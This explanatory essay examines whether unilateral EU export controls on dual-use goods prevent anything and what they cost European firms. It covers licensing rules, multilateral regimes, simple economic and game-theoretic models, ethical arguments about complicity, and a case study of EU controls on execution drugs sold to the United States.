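# EU export controls without matching controls elsewhere: do they prevent anything, and what do they cost European firms?

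## How the EU controls exports, and when it acts alone

An export control is a legal rule that bans an item from leaving a territory or requires a government's permission first. Governments have controlled weapons exports for centuries. Many modern controls cover dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, lasers, encryption software and many chemicals. The European Union has had common legislation on dual-use exports since 1994, but its 27 member states still run the licensing offices and make the decisions.

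For most of these items, Europe is one supplier among several. A control is unilateral when the EU restricts an export and the other major suppliers do not. Critics expect the buyer to go elsewhere, so that only European firms lose. Defenders reply that a refusal can still delay the buyer or raise the price, that it ends Europe's part in whatever the buyer does, and that other states may follow. To judge between them, we need to know how an ordinary control works and how often the EU can act alone.

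### One sale, from application to decision

The main law is *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation. Its Annex I is the EU's control list, which has over 1,800 items in ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (June 2026). Anything on the list needs a licence (called an "authorisation" in the legal text) before it leaves the EU's customs territory. Emailing software to a recipient abroad counts as an export, and so does describing controlled technology over the telephone.

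Suppose an Austrian company wants to sell triethanolamine to a cosmetics factory in Vietnam. Héau, Maletta and Brockmann, in *Export Control* (2025), give this chemical as an example of the dual-use problem because soap and beauty firms use it widely but it is also a precursor for mustard gas. The company applies to the Austrian authority, since a firm gets its licence from the state where it is established. It has to name the end-user, the destination and the intended use, and normally supplies an end-use statement. If the chemical is in a German warehouse, the Austrian authority must consult Germany, which has ten working days to raise a binding objection.

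The authority then checks whether another member state has refused an "essentially identical transaction", meaning an item with the same characteristics for the same end-user. If one has, Austria must consult that state before deciding. It may still approve the export, but it must then explain its decision to the other member states and the Commission. Under Article 15 of the Dual-Use Regulation, it also weighs international commitments, sanctions, foreign and security policy (including human rights), and the risk that someone diverts the goods along the way. Each member state sets its own deadline for this process.

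A licence normally lasts up to two years and is valid throughout the EU. An authority that refuses one reports the refusal, or denial, to every other member state and to the Commission, so a company turned down in one country can't try the same deal in another without the authorities there knowing. The denial remains valid until the state that issued it revokes it, with a review every three years.

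Most sales get much lighter treatment. Under a general licence, any exporter who meets the published conditions can ship without a separate decision on each sale. The most used general licence, EU001, covers exports to the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A global licence falls between a general and an individual one, and lets one exporter send a type of item to several customers or countries. It usually requires the firm to run an internal compliance programme, with its own procedures for screening buyers and uses.

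### Where the list comes from

The Commission compiles Annex I mostly from the lists of four multilateral regimes, which are informal groups of supplier states that agree on what to control. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from the mid-1970s, after India's first nuclear test. The Australia Group followed in 1985, after UN investigations into the Iran–Iraq War found evidence that both sides had obtained chemical weapons materials from Western countries. The Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) covers missiles and drones that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) covers conventional arms and related dual-use items. It replaced COCOM, the Cold War committee through which NATO states and a few allies kept technology from the Soviet bloc.

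The regimes decide by consensus, so a single member can block a new entry. They are not treaties, and each government has to write their decisions into its own law. States accept this slow arrangement because, as Héau and colleagues write, controlling an item alone has limited effect unless a state has a monopoly on it. Coordination also keeps exporters in different countries on roughly equal terms.

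Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation ties Annex I, the EU control list, to what member states have accepted in these regimes. The Commission updates the list by delegated act, a quick procedure that needs no new law from the Parliament and the Council. A second European Commission *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (July 2026) lists six such updates between September 2021 and December 2025. Russia, a member of three of the four regimes, has vetoed new entries in recent years, and the latest EU updates partly work around those vetoes.

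Membership of the multilateral regimes is uneven. The EU itself is a full member only of the Australia Group. According to the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), Cyprus was outside the Wassenaar Arrangement and eight member states were outside the missile regime, although all of them must apply the resulting list. The larger gap is China. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta write in a June 2026 backgrounder for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but that its applications to the other three regimes stalled over members' concerns about its proliferation record. A control that every regime member applies can therefore still leave out a very large supplier.

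### Going beyond the list

The EU and its member states have several legal routes to restrict items that no regime has listed. These routes differ considerably in who decides and how widely the restrictions apply.

The oldest kind is the catch-all control in Article 4 of the Dual-Use Regulation. An authority can require a licence for any unlisted item by informing the exporter that it may be used for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for military goods that left the EU illegally. An exporter who already knows of such a use must report it. Member states may also require a licence as soon as the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use, and Luxembourg and Hungary are among those that do (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Catch-alls are flexible, but authorities generally apply them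 by privately notifying one firm, so its competitors may never hear of the restriction.

Article 5 applies the same mechanism to cyber-surveillance items, which are products specially designed for covertly monitoring people through their data and communications. It covers cases where somebody may use these products for internal repression, or to seriously violate human rights or humanitarian law. If all 27 member states notify the same licence requirement for the same kind of transaction, the Commission publishes it. The result comes close to a common EU control that is not based on a multilateral regime. As of January 2024, nobody had tested the provision in this way.

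Under Article 9, a single member state can adopt its own control list for reasons of public security or human rights. Spain did so in May 2023 for technologies including quantum computing and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and the Netherlands did so in June 2023 for chip-making equipment. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *EU updates dual-use control list*, also names France, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. The Commission publishes a compilation of these lists, most recently in July 2026 (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). Article 10 allows any other member state to require a licence for the same items, provided it tells the exporter that they may be put to a use of concern.

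The European Commission's White Paper found that most member states applied, or planned to apply, other states' lists only through individual notices, and that some had no legal basis for anything more public. The state that wrote the list does not learn whether others have applied it. Goods also move freely inside the single market. The White Paper gives the example of a Spanish exporter who may not ship a product out of the EU from Spain but can sell it to a customer in a member state without the same control, and the product can then legally go on to its original destination. Article 11 partly closes this gap by letting a member state require a licence for such a transfer, but only when the seller or the authority knows that the goods are bound for a destination outside the EU and will not be processed on the way.

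Two further instruments lie outside the Dual-Use Regulation. The Anti-Torture Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/125* (2019), restricts trade in goods used for execution and torture, and its common EU list does not derive from the four regimes. Conventional arms come under a 2008 Common Position, which replaced a code of conduct that was only politically binding. It binds governments to common criteria, such as human rights and the risk of prolonging a conflict. Governments still license arms exports themselves, and two of them can apply the same criteria to the same buyer and reach opposite decisions.

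The 2024 White Paper concluded that the EU lacked the legal provisions to adopt uniform export controls independently of the regimes, "except in very limited areas". It listed Article 5 and the coordination of national lists as exceptions, but described the coordination as unlikely to produce uniform controls. The Parliament and the Council can always pass an ordinary law, as they did on torture goods, but the EU has no standing power to impose such controls quickly. Wholly unilateral EU controls are too rare to settle whether acting alone works. Much of the evidence has to come from single member states and from other countries, above all the United States, that imposed controls before their allies did.

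### Export controls and sanctions

Bromley and Maletta, writing for SIPRI, distinguish export controls from trade sanctions by target and purpose, though the two can feel the same to a firm that loses an order. Export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and are meant to stop the spread or misuse of dangerous items. Sanctions target a particular state or end-user in order to change its behaviour.

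On 25 November 2026 the Council of the EU's *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026) announced restrictions on 15 Russian entities for supporting Russia's military industry. The Council also removed one entity from the list. The Brussels Times reported in *Russia's military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026) that this entity had stopped the conduct that put it there and had given assurances that it would not trade sensitive goods with Russia. Such restrictions aim to change conduct, whereas an official considering the triethanolamine sale has no interest in changing Vietnamese policy and is trying to work out where the drums will end up.

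Export controls and sanctions overlap. The military catch-all in Article 4 applies only where an arms embargo exists, and an embargo is a sanction. The EU's list of advanced goods barred from Russia is also structured much like Annex I. But sanctions and export controls have separate legal bases and decision-making rules. This difference matters because the White Paper's finding concerns export controls in the narrow sense. The EU can use sanctions to impose a uniform ban on dual-use exports to one country without the consent of any export control regime. It has done so against Russia, alongside a large coalition.

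### How much trade the controls touch

In 2024 member states authorised dual-use exports worth EUR 77.6 billion, or 3% of all goods exported from the EU, according to the European Commission's June 2026 report. They refused 487 exports, worth EUR 0.2 billion. Licensing therefore mostly supervises trade rather than blocking it. Surveillance items have separate statistics. The authorised total is uncertain because EUR 36.5 billion of it comes from global licences, which often carry estimated or open-ended values. China was the biggest destination under individual licences, with EUR 9.6 billion or 36% of their value.

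Authorities issued 487 refusals and 18,549 individual licences that year. If most of the refusals were of individual applications, which seems likely, they refused about one for every 38 they granted. The refusals equal only about 0.4% of the year's 133,470 authorisations and notifications, but that comparison is less fair because officials did not assess most of those sales one at a time. The total includes 89,388 entries under EU general licences, nearly all of them for the ten partner countries of EU001, and 23,406 under national general licences.

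Even this ratio is poor evidence of weak controls, because a firm that expects a refusal has good reason not to apply. Every other licensing authority in the EU would be told of the refusal and would consider it whenever anyone proposed the same sale. Compliance programmes also screen out doubtful customers before a firm applies for a licence. None of these abandoned sales is counted among the 487. But lenient officials would produce an equally low number, and the published figures are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations. The EUR 0.2 billion is also not an estimate of what the controls cost European firms, since it leaves out orders they never pursued, customers who got tired of waiting, and the salaries of compliance staff.

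The Commission began an overall evaluation of the Dual-Use Regulation in June 2026. It will examine, among other things, whether the rules have kept a level playing field inside the single market and helped European dual-use industries compete abroad, according to *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. Outsiders will not see all of the data, because the regulation's preamble allows for confidentiality where publication might help non-EU suppliers to "undercut restrictive licensing decisions by Member States". The drafters evidently expected some buyers turned away in Europe to find another seller.

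## The argument against acting alone, and the replies to it

Politicians have long defended arms sales by saying that a refused buyer would find another seller. After the Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters in September 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called the origin of the gas "a rather immaterial point", since the police "could buy CS gas from the US". In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, the philosopher James Christensen uses the term "inconsequence argument" for the claim that a sale does no extra harm if someone else would have made it anyway.

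Critics of unilateral export controls usually add three claims to the one about other sellers: that firms will move production or development abroad, that European companies will lose sales, scale and research money, and that the control is therefore only symbolic, expressing Europe's values without changing what the buyer ends up with. Evidence for one of these four claims is often not evidence for another.

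### Four claims that can come apart

Whether buyers switch depends on the market outside the control. Christensen points out that, besides identifying another willing seller, we need to know how much the buyer wants and by when, what other suppliers can deliver by then and at what price, and whether their governments might refuse a licence too. Buyers tend to have a reason for choosing a supplier, such as price or quality, so Christensen would presume that a sale makes a difference until the evidence shows otherwise. The Trump administration presumed the opposite in 2019, when Congress voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Defense One's *‘If We Don’t Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will’ Is a Myth* (2023) disputes some of the assumptions behind the administration's view.

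Displacement is the shift of sales, production or development to places the control does not reach. Sales can shift without any factory moving. If Austria refused to license the triethanolamine from the earlier example, the buyer could probably order it elsewhere within weeks, and no chemical company would relocate over one lost order. Development can also shift when there is no other seller, because the buyer then has the strongest reason to develop its own product. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says American restrictions led China to speed up its investment in substitutes considerably.

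Trade figures can mix these effects together. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, found that American chip exports fell after unilateral US controls on China, while exports of chip-making equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. This is good evidence that trade shifted, but since the increase was in equipment rather than chips, it does not show that other sellers replaced the missing American chips one for one.

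In *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation*, Bauer and Pandya give the usual account of how export controls harm firms. A firm that exports less spreads its fixed costs over fewer sales, earns less to spend on research and eventually falls behind. They cite a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that American companies would lose USD 83 billion and 124,000 jobs if their semiconductor sales to China fell to zero, with USD 12 billion a year less for research. That scenario is fairly extreme, and the Chamber represents business. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, describes the empirical evidence on domestic costs as limited. It uses the 2014 American restrictions on exports to Russia as a natural experiment and finds that they made US firms less likely to export the targeted goods there.

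A firm loses the sale whether or not the buyer finds another source. If the firm was the only source, the control works as intended and the firm still loses the order. So even very large European losses don't show whether the control was only symbolic. That conclusion requires an extreme form of the first claim, in which other sellers replace nearly everything, promptly, at about the same price and quality.

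### What a refusal prevents and what it costs

Suppose European firms supply a share *s* of what a buyer wants, and other suppliers replace a fraction *r* of that share once the EU blocks the sale. The control then prevents the buyer from getting *s*(1 − *r*), while European firms lose sales of *s*. The numbers below are invented for illustration and assume a buyer who wants 100 units.

| Illustrative figures | Competitive market | Chokepoint |
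|---|---|---|
| European supply before the control (*s*) | 30 | 90 |
| Units that other suppliers replace | 27 | 9 |
| Fraction replaced (*r*) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Units prevented, *s*(1 − *r*) | 3 | 81 |
| Units of sales European firms lose | 30 | 90 |
| Lost sales per unit prevented, 1/(1 − *r*) | 10 | 1.1 |

In the competitive market, European firms lose ten sales for each unit kept from the buyer. At the chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that nobody can quickly replace a refused sale, they lose barely more than one. This ratio depends only on *r*, not on the European share *s*. A larger share increases lost sales and units kept from the buyer in the same proportion.

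In practice *s* and *r* are connected. Rivals who already sell the buyer 70 units have to sell 39% more to add another 27. Rivals who sell 10 would have to multiply their sales by ten to replace all 90 European units. This is partly why economists treat near-monopoly as different in kind from a large market share. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) uses the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's account, in which a state holds a chokepoint when a critical flow runs through a single channel under its control, and nobody holds one when the buyer has several channels. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, likewise finds that power over a buyer grows disproportionately as a country approaches control of the whole supply. But market share can mislead, because a supplier with 30% may be irreplaceable for a year if its rivals' factories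 are full, and one with 90% may be easy to replace if the product is simple to make.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, build a far more detailed model of severed trade on the same idea. Their "unrecovered share", the part of lost trade for which nobody finds a new partner, corresponds to 1 − *r*. They also add two things to the simple version.

Some trade always evades a ban. If a fifth of the European goods still reached the buyer through smuggling or resale, the chokepoint control above would prevent about 65 units instead of 81. Sellers, like buyers, also look for new partners, so *s* is an upper limit on what European firms lose. If rivals have no spare capacity and fill the buyer's order by neglecting their other customers, European firms can supply those customers instead. The buyer then gets its goods, European firms lose little, and the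 control mostly changes who trades with whom. If the rivals have spare capacity, European firms are more likely to lose the full amount.

### Delay, price and quality

Counting units leaves out the delays and higher prices that defenders of unilateral controls point to. These are also preventive effects, as is a loss of quality.

Delay can matter more than the permanent shortfall. Take the competitive market again, and suppose the buyer wants its 100 units for a five-year programme, or 500 unit-years of use. The buyer loses 27 unit-years because the 27 replacement units arrive a year late, and another 15 because 3 units never arrive. The total loss is 42 unit-years, or 8.4% of the programme, although the buyer is short of only 3% of the goods.

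If replacement sellers charge more, a fixed budget buys fewer units. A buyer that has set aside 30 for European units at a price of 1 each can buy only 24 replacements at 1.25. The fraction replaced falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and the quantity prevented doubles from 3 to 6. A government that badly wants the goods can take the money from another programme, but that programme then has less to spend. Christensen makes the same point from the seller's side, since a cheap offer frees money that an oppressive government may spend on more weapons. For goods that dozens of firms make, though, one seller's exit will hardly move the price. Quality is harder to put into numbers, but a replacement that does 80% of the job is in effect a fifth of a unit short.

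Bauer and Pandya warn that unilateral controls may have a strong effect at first that later fades. If *r* at the chokepoint rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over ten years as the buyer develops substitutes, a control that prevented 81 units at the start prevents 9 at the end, while European firms still lose up to 90. The value of a delay also depends on what happens in the meantime, since a year can be decisive in a war but nearly irrelevant to a thirty-year weapons programme.

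*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of COCOM, the Cold War export control committee, argues that the Soviet Union fell behind because its economic system could not absorb and spread the key technologies it obtained, not because it failed to obtain others. A buyer's poor results are therefore weak evidence that a control worked, unless we also know what reached the buyer.

### Why suppliers undercut one another

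Whether other suppliers fill the gap, as the argument has assumed so far, depends on what they gain and how much they fear the buyer. Suppose Europe and a rival could each fill a contract worth 4, and would split it if both sell. If the buyer gets the goods, both suffer some harm, for instance because the buyer becomes a military threat to them. If only one refuses to sell, the buyer still gets the goods from the other. The payoffs below are invented and list Europe first and the rival second.

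| What the two states do | Harm of 3 to each | Harm of 5 to each |
|---|---|---|
| Both sell | −1, −1 | −3, −3 |
| Europe refuses, the rival sells | −3, 1 | −5, −1 |
| Europe sells, the rival refuses | 1, −3 | −1, −5 |
| Both refuse | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With a harm of 3, Europe does better by selling, whether or not the rival does. It gets −1 instead of −3 if the rival sells, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival refuses. The rival reasons the same way, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sell and get −1, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both refused.

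With a harm of 5, Europe still prefers to sell if the rival sells. But if the rival refuses, Europe prefers to refuse too, because the harm exceeds the value of the whole contract. Each state would therefore restrain itself if it could trust the other to do the same. This is true only when the harm is above 4, the value of the contract. If the harm is below 2, both states are better off selling, so there is nothing to coordinate.

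Refusing alone can make sense only if it prevents some harm. By refusing, Europe gives up its part of the contract, 4*s*, and avoids harm of 5*s*(1 − *r*), where *s* is now written as a fraction. It would give up 1.2 to avoid 0.15 in the competitive market, and 3.6 to avoid 4.05 at the chokepoint. With these payoffs, a purely self-interested Europe should act alone only if others can replace less than a fifth of what it sells.

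Real suppliers also disagree about what counts as harm. A government that sees no harm in spying on dissidents will sell surveillance tools whatever Europe does. Even states that share a fear find restraint hard to sustain. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes COCOM's conditions for coordination as highly favourable, yet its members mistrusted one another and broke the rules. In the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair of the 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers. Frustrated with enforcement, Washington imposed controls on its own allies, which caused political crises.

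Compensation is a gentler way to change the payoffs. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies if it wants the allies to stay. In the table's terms, a payment of slightly more than 1 to each state that refuses to sell turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which each state refuses if the other does.

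### Going first, and bargaining

The payoff table also helps to test the reply that a first mover brings others along. When the harm is 5, a rival that sees Europe firmly refuse the sale has the assurance it was waiting for, and refuses too. When the harm is 3, the rival responds to the same refusal by taking the entire contract. Going first can therefore win over states that share the concern and lack only the assurance that others will refuse, but it does little to persuade states that would rather have the business.

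*The power of control*, from the European think tank ECFR, recounts how the United States restricted advanced chip technology to China on its own in October 2022 and reached an unpublicised accord with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023. Three months is very fast for export controls. But Washington also had leverage, because the foreign direct product rule lets it block the sale of goods made in other countries if their makers used American technology, as Bauer and Pandya explain. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation has no equivalent. Followers also take risks that the table leaves out, such as retaliation, which China threatened against the Netherlands and Japan. I would not infer from this precedent that others will follow when the EU goes first.

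The claim that controls give Europe bargaining power combines two claims, one of which concerns allies. The US wants European controls and has to ask for them. ECFR argues that the American desire to bring allies along lets Europeans influence US policy, provided they are more united. This bargaining power is probably greatest before Europe has agreed to anything.

Europe's power over the buyer depends on *r*. Bhattathiripad and Veetil define economic power as the capacity to harm another country more than oneself by withdrawing from trade. A European threat to withdraw from the competitive market above would not meet that definition, since the buyer would go short of 3 units and European firms would lose up to 30. They also estimate what would happen if each pair of 80 economies stopped trading altogether, and find that China would be damaged less than every partner except the United States.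 A single European country with one irreplaceable product might therefore win a dispute over that product but still be the weaker party if the conflict spread to other trade. Using economic power also tends to weaken it. Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant state can gain by committing itself to limit coercion, because other countries respond to pressure by making themselves less dependent.

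### Selling when someone else would

The remaining reply from defenders is that Europe should not supply a torturer, even if another seller would step in and the controls prevented nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this question in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover 2003). His examples are a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because someone else would otherwise take it, and British arms supplies to apartheid South Africa. If "someone else would do it" were a valid excuse, it would also excuse a hired killer, because another killer would take the job.

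Glover nevertheless takes the excuse seriously and looks for consequences it leaves out. A scientist who refuses on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these side effects are "spirals", in which each person's choice makes the next person more likely to choose the same way. An export refusal could also start a spiral if it made other states more likely to refuse. Glover thinks such effects often justify refusing, but not necessarily in every case.

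Someone who wants to refuse even then needs what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's statement that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover is sceptical of it. In an example by Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a traveller shoots one. A traveller who refuses avoids killing anyone, but nineteen people who could have been saved die.

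That objection seems weaker for export controls. If another seller fully replaces Europe, the refusal leaves the victims no worse off, and the cost falls on European firms and their workers. Christensen discusses a closer variant by Victor Tadros, in which the soldiers will kill one captive in any case, and the traveller can do it instead and receive some jellybeans. Tadros thinks it is surely wrong to accept. Christensen notes, however, that the traveller intends the death, while an exporter may only foresee the misuse. The refusal could still leave the victims worse off if the replacement seller attaches fewer conditions to the goods than a European one would have.

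Another argument is that selling while allies refuse is unfair, because the seller profits from their restraint. Glover gives fairness little weight when shirking leaves nobody with a heavier burden, but the teaching notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) reply that people who care about fairness object to shirking whether or not it burdens anyone.

Christensen tries to answer the inconsequence argument by identifying a harm that remains even if another seller steps in. People living under an oppressive government may reasonably see a foreign state's willingness to arm it as contempt for their interests, and that insult hurts them. Only one state can make a given sale, but several can court the same government at once, for example by inviting it to arms fairs, and each offer adds an insult. A refusal that has no effect on the buyer's arsenal may still spare the victims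 an insult, in which case calling it "only symbolic" is too dismissive. But the argument applies only if the victims know about the offer, so it fits a publicised arms fair much better than an obscure machine component. Christensen also accepts that the insult is one harm to weigh against any benefits of the sale.

I find the complicity reply persuasive for a narrow group of goods whose likely use is itself the abuse. It is not a reason to think that a control prevents anything, and a government that relies on it should say so.

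### Foreign availability in American law

American law has tried to create a legal test for foreign availability, which means that a buyer can get a comparable item, in sufficient quantity, from a supplier outside the control. According to International Business-Government Counsellors, the United States recognised after the Second World War that its military controls would fail if it alone applied them to goods that were freely available elsewhere.

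For a time, the test was binding in US law. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reported that the export control statute, as Congress amended it in 1988, allowed unilateral national-security controls only on items without foreign availability. A separate section covered foreign-policy controls.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (United States Code, *Export Control Reform*, 2019) is looser. Its statement of policy says that unilateral controls on widely available items "generally are less effective" and that the government should limit them to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. It also calls for continuous evaluation of how controls affect American competitiveness, and the President must seek the cooperation of other governments. The Secretary of Commerce must set up a process to assess whether a foreign item is comparable in quality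 and available in sufficient quantities to make a control or a licence denial ineffective. The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity", but the Act does not require anyone to lift the control. The test does not mention price or delivery time, although officials could presumably consider both when judging a control's effectiveness.

Under the Act, the Secretary of State must propose emerging and foundational technologies, meaning new or basic technologies that the government considers essential to national security, to the relevant multilateral regime. If the regime has not listed an item within three years, the head of the responsible agency may decide whether national security warrants keeping the unilateral control. The law firm Akin Gump, in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, explains that this essentially codified an existing practice, under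 which the United States could control an item alone as long as it worked to make the control multilateral within three years. American law thus allows a unilateral control as a possible first step and provides an occasion to reconsider it, though the control does not expire automatically. Article 15 of the Dual-Use Regulation, which sets out what European licensing authorities must weigh, does not list foreign availability.

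### Five questions for any control

The claims and the replies turn on facts that differ from one control to the next. Five questions bring out most of them.

1. Who else could supply a comparable item, how much of it and how soon? This gives a first estimate of *r*, which should count the buyer's own industry as a possible supplier.
2. What did the buyer actually get? Willing sellers sometimes fail to deliver, and banned goods sometimes arrive through smugglers.
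3. How long did the buyer wait, and what did it pay? If the replacement was worse, that belongs here too.
4. What did the firms under the control lose, after subtracting the goods they managed to sell to other customers? Lost research money and relocated development may take years to appear.
5. Did other suppliers adopt parallel measures, meaning substantially similar controls on the same item? If they did, it matters whether they were following the first mover, responding to pressure or acting on a concern they already had.

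## Drugs used in executions: an EU control that other suppliers did not share

Most American executions are by lethal injection, and until 2010 most of the states that carried them out relied on the hospital anaesthetic sodium thiopental. One company, Hospira of Illinois, supplied the whole country. Hospira suspended production in the summer of 2009 because the firm that made the active ingredient had stopped, according to Marris's January 2011 article *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*. The shortage therefore began before any European government had acted.

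### How the supply closed

The states then looked for another seller, as critics of unilateral controls expect refused buyers to do. Arizona and California, among others, imported thiopental from Dream Pharma in London. In *Lethal Injection Then and Now*, the American law professor Corinna Barrett Lain (2026) describes this supplier as two desks and a filing cabinet at the back of a driving school. On 30 November 2010 the British government banned exports of thiopental to the United States. The ban could be complete because, as a spokesperson put it, "the only trade we were doing on this drug was for capital punishment".

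Hospira meanwhile planned to resume production of the drug near Milan. Italian officials demanded a guarantee that none of it would be used in executions, which Hospira could not give because it did not control who bought from its wholesalers. It gave up the drug on 21 January 2011. Italy's demand was a condition on a factory, not an export control, but it probably hurt American prisons more than the British ban did, because Hospira was the only American maker.

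Oklahoma had already switched to pentobarbital, a sedative that doctors also use against epilepsy, and other states followed. The American market again had a single supplier, the Danish company Lundbeck. In January 2011 a Lundbeck spokeswoman told Marris that the company had no legal means of controlling its drug's use in executions. By the middle of the year Lundbeck was trying to block sales to prisons by commercial means, while still selling pentobarbital for patients, as Levitz (2011) reported in *Capital punishment*. Novartis in Switzerland and Kayem in India also acted that year to keep thiopental away from American executioners.

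### Why the EU chose licences

The 2005 Anti-Torture Regulation generally bans trade in goods with no practical use except execution or torture, such as gallows and electric chairs. Goods that also have legitimate uses, such as pepper spray, need a licence. On 20 December 2011, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1352/2011* added a class of barbiturates to the licensing list. It names four drugs (amobarbital, pentobarbital, secobarbital and thiopental) and the sodium salt of each.

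According to the preamble, the Commission did not ban these exports because the drugs were developed for anaesthesia and sedation, among other uses, and hospitals outside Europe need them. Exporters had also objected to their "involuntary association" with executions, and a stated aim was to put all EU exporters of these medicines under uniform conditions. Industry usually complains that a control puts it at a disadvantage, but these exporters already disliked the trade, and a common rule meant that no European competitor could take it over.

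*European Union tightens rules on export of death drug* (Carreau, 2012) reports that Reprieve, a London group that opposes the death penalty, asked for a catch-all clause covering any drug that a prison might use in an execution. The Commission instead listed only the barbiturates.

Execution drugs now have their own list, Annex IV, with fairly light licensing. Exporters can use a general licence for countries that have abolished the death penalty and confirmed this in an international commitment. For the United States, a company can obtain a global licence that covers many shipments if it shows that it has controls to prevent sales for executions. This condition extends the rule's reach because a manufacturer's sales contract can bind an American wholesaler, over which an EU licensing office has no authority.

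Member states rarely refuse licences. The European Commission's 2020 review of the Regulation counted 804 licences and 13 refusals between 2017 and 2019, for torture-related goods and drugs together. In 2023 member states granted 214 licences and refused six, and the Commission reported that all six refusals concerned irritant sprays or the chemicals for them. As with dual-use goods, these figures leave out sales that nobody proposed because they would obviously have been refused.

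### What happened to executions

The yearly totals below come from the Death Penalty Information Center (2026), an American non-profit. The 2026 figure is derived from *Map of States With Most Executions as Death Row Pastor Depicts TX* (Miller and Mesa, 2026), which on 20 November reported 153 executions since the start of 2022.

| Year | Executions | Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
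| 2009 | 52 | 2015 | 28 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2010 | 46 | 2016 | 20 | 2022 | 18 |
| 2011 | 43 | 2017 | 23 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2018 | 25 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2013 | 39 | 2019 | 22 | 2025 | 47 |
| 2014 | 35 | 2020 | 17 | 2026 | 39 (to 20 November) |

American executions would probably have fallen somewhat even without the controls. They fell by 62% between 2009 and 2016, but they had fallen by the same percentage between 1999 and 2008, from 98 to 37, before there was any shortage of drugs. American courts also hand down far fewer death sentences than they once did (23 in 2025, against a peak of 325 in 1986). There were 43 executions in 2011, the last year before the EU control, and 43 again in 2012, the first full year under it.

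If executions had stayed at their 2009–2011 average of 47 a year, there would have been 611 between 2012 and 2024, but there were 330. The drug shortage can explain only part of that difference of 281. The fall in death sentences, litigation, changing politics and the pandemic, which coincided with the low of 11 executions in 2021, also contributed.

Evidence from individual states is more convincing than the national totals. Levitz reported that by December 2011 the thiopental shortage had delayed or cancelled executions in five states. In *Courts, Culture, and the Lethal Injection Stalemate*, the law professor Eric Berger (2020) cites a later count of twelve states where problems of all kinds with lethal injection had put executions on hold. Of the 28 states that had the death penalty in 2020, only twelve had executed anyone since the start of 2015.

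Berger also notes that some states kept carrying out executions regularly, so it must have been possible to get the drugs. Where public support for the death penalty was lukewarm, officials had good reason not to try very hard to get them. In the earlier model, the fraction replaced, *r*, was close to 1 in a determined state and much lower in a hesitant one.

A delay matters greatly to a prisoner, and it can become permanent if the politics change in the meantime. California was among the states that imported British thiopental in 2010. Its governor suspended executions in 2019 and in November 2026 announced plans to commute more than 500 death sentences, although most of the commutations need the approval of the state's supreme court. These decisions had other causes, but only prisoners who were still alive could benefit from them. A shortage can also speed up executions. In April 2017,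 Arkansas scheduled seven executions in eleven days because its drugs were about to expire, and it carried out four.

### Separating the law from everything else

Gibson and Lain (2015), in *Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace*, call European governments the "true change agents" and argue that the companies' refusals followed from government action. Berger finds that too simple, because drug makers, investors, doctors, federal regulators and defence lawyers all obstructed executions, mostly without coordinating and often without taking any position on the death penalty.

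The timing supports Gibson and Lain's account of how the change began. Company disapproval achieved very little in the decade before Italy and Britain intervened. Abbott Laboratories asked American prisons in 2001 not to use its thiopental in executions, and Hospira later made similar requests, but the wholesalers kept selling and the prisons kept buying. Every major maker adopted contracts and distribution systems designed to keep its drugs out of executions only after the two countries intervened.

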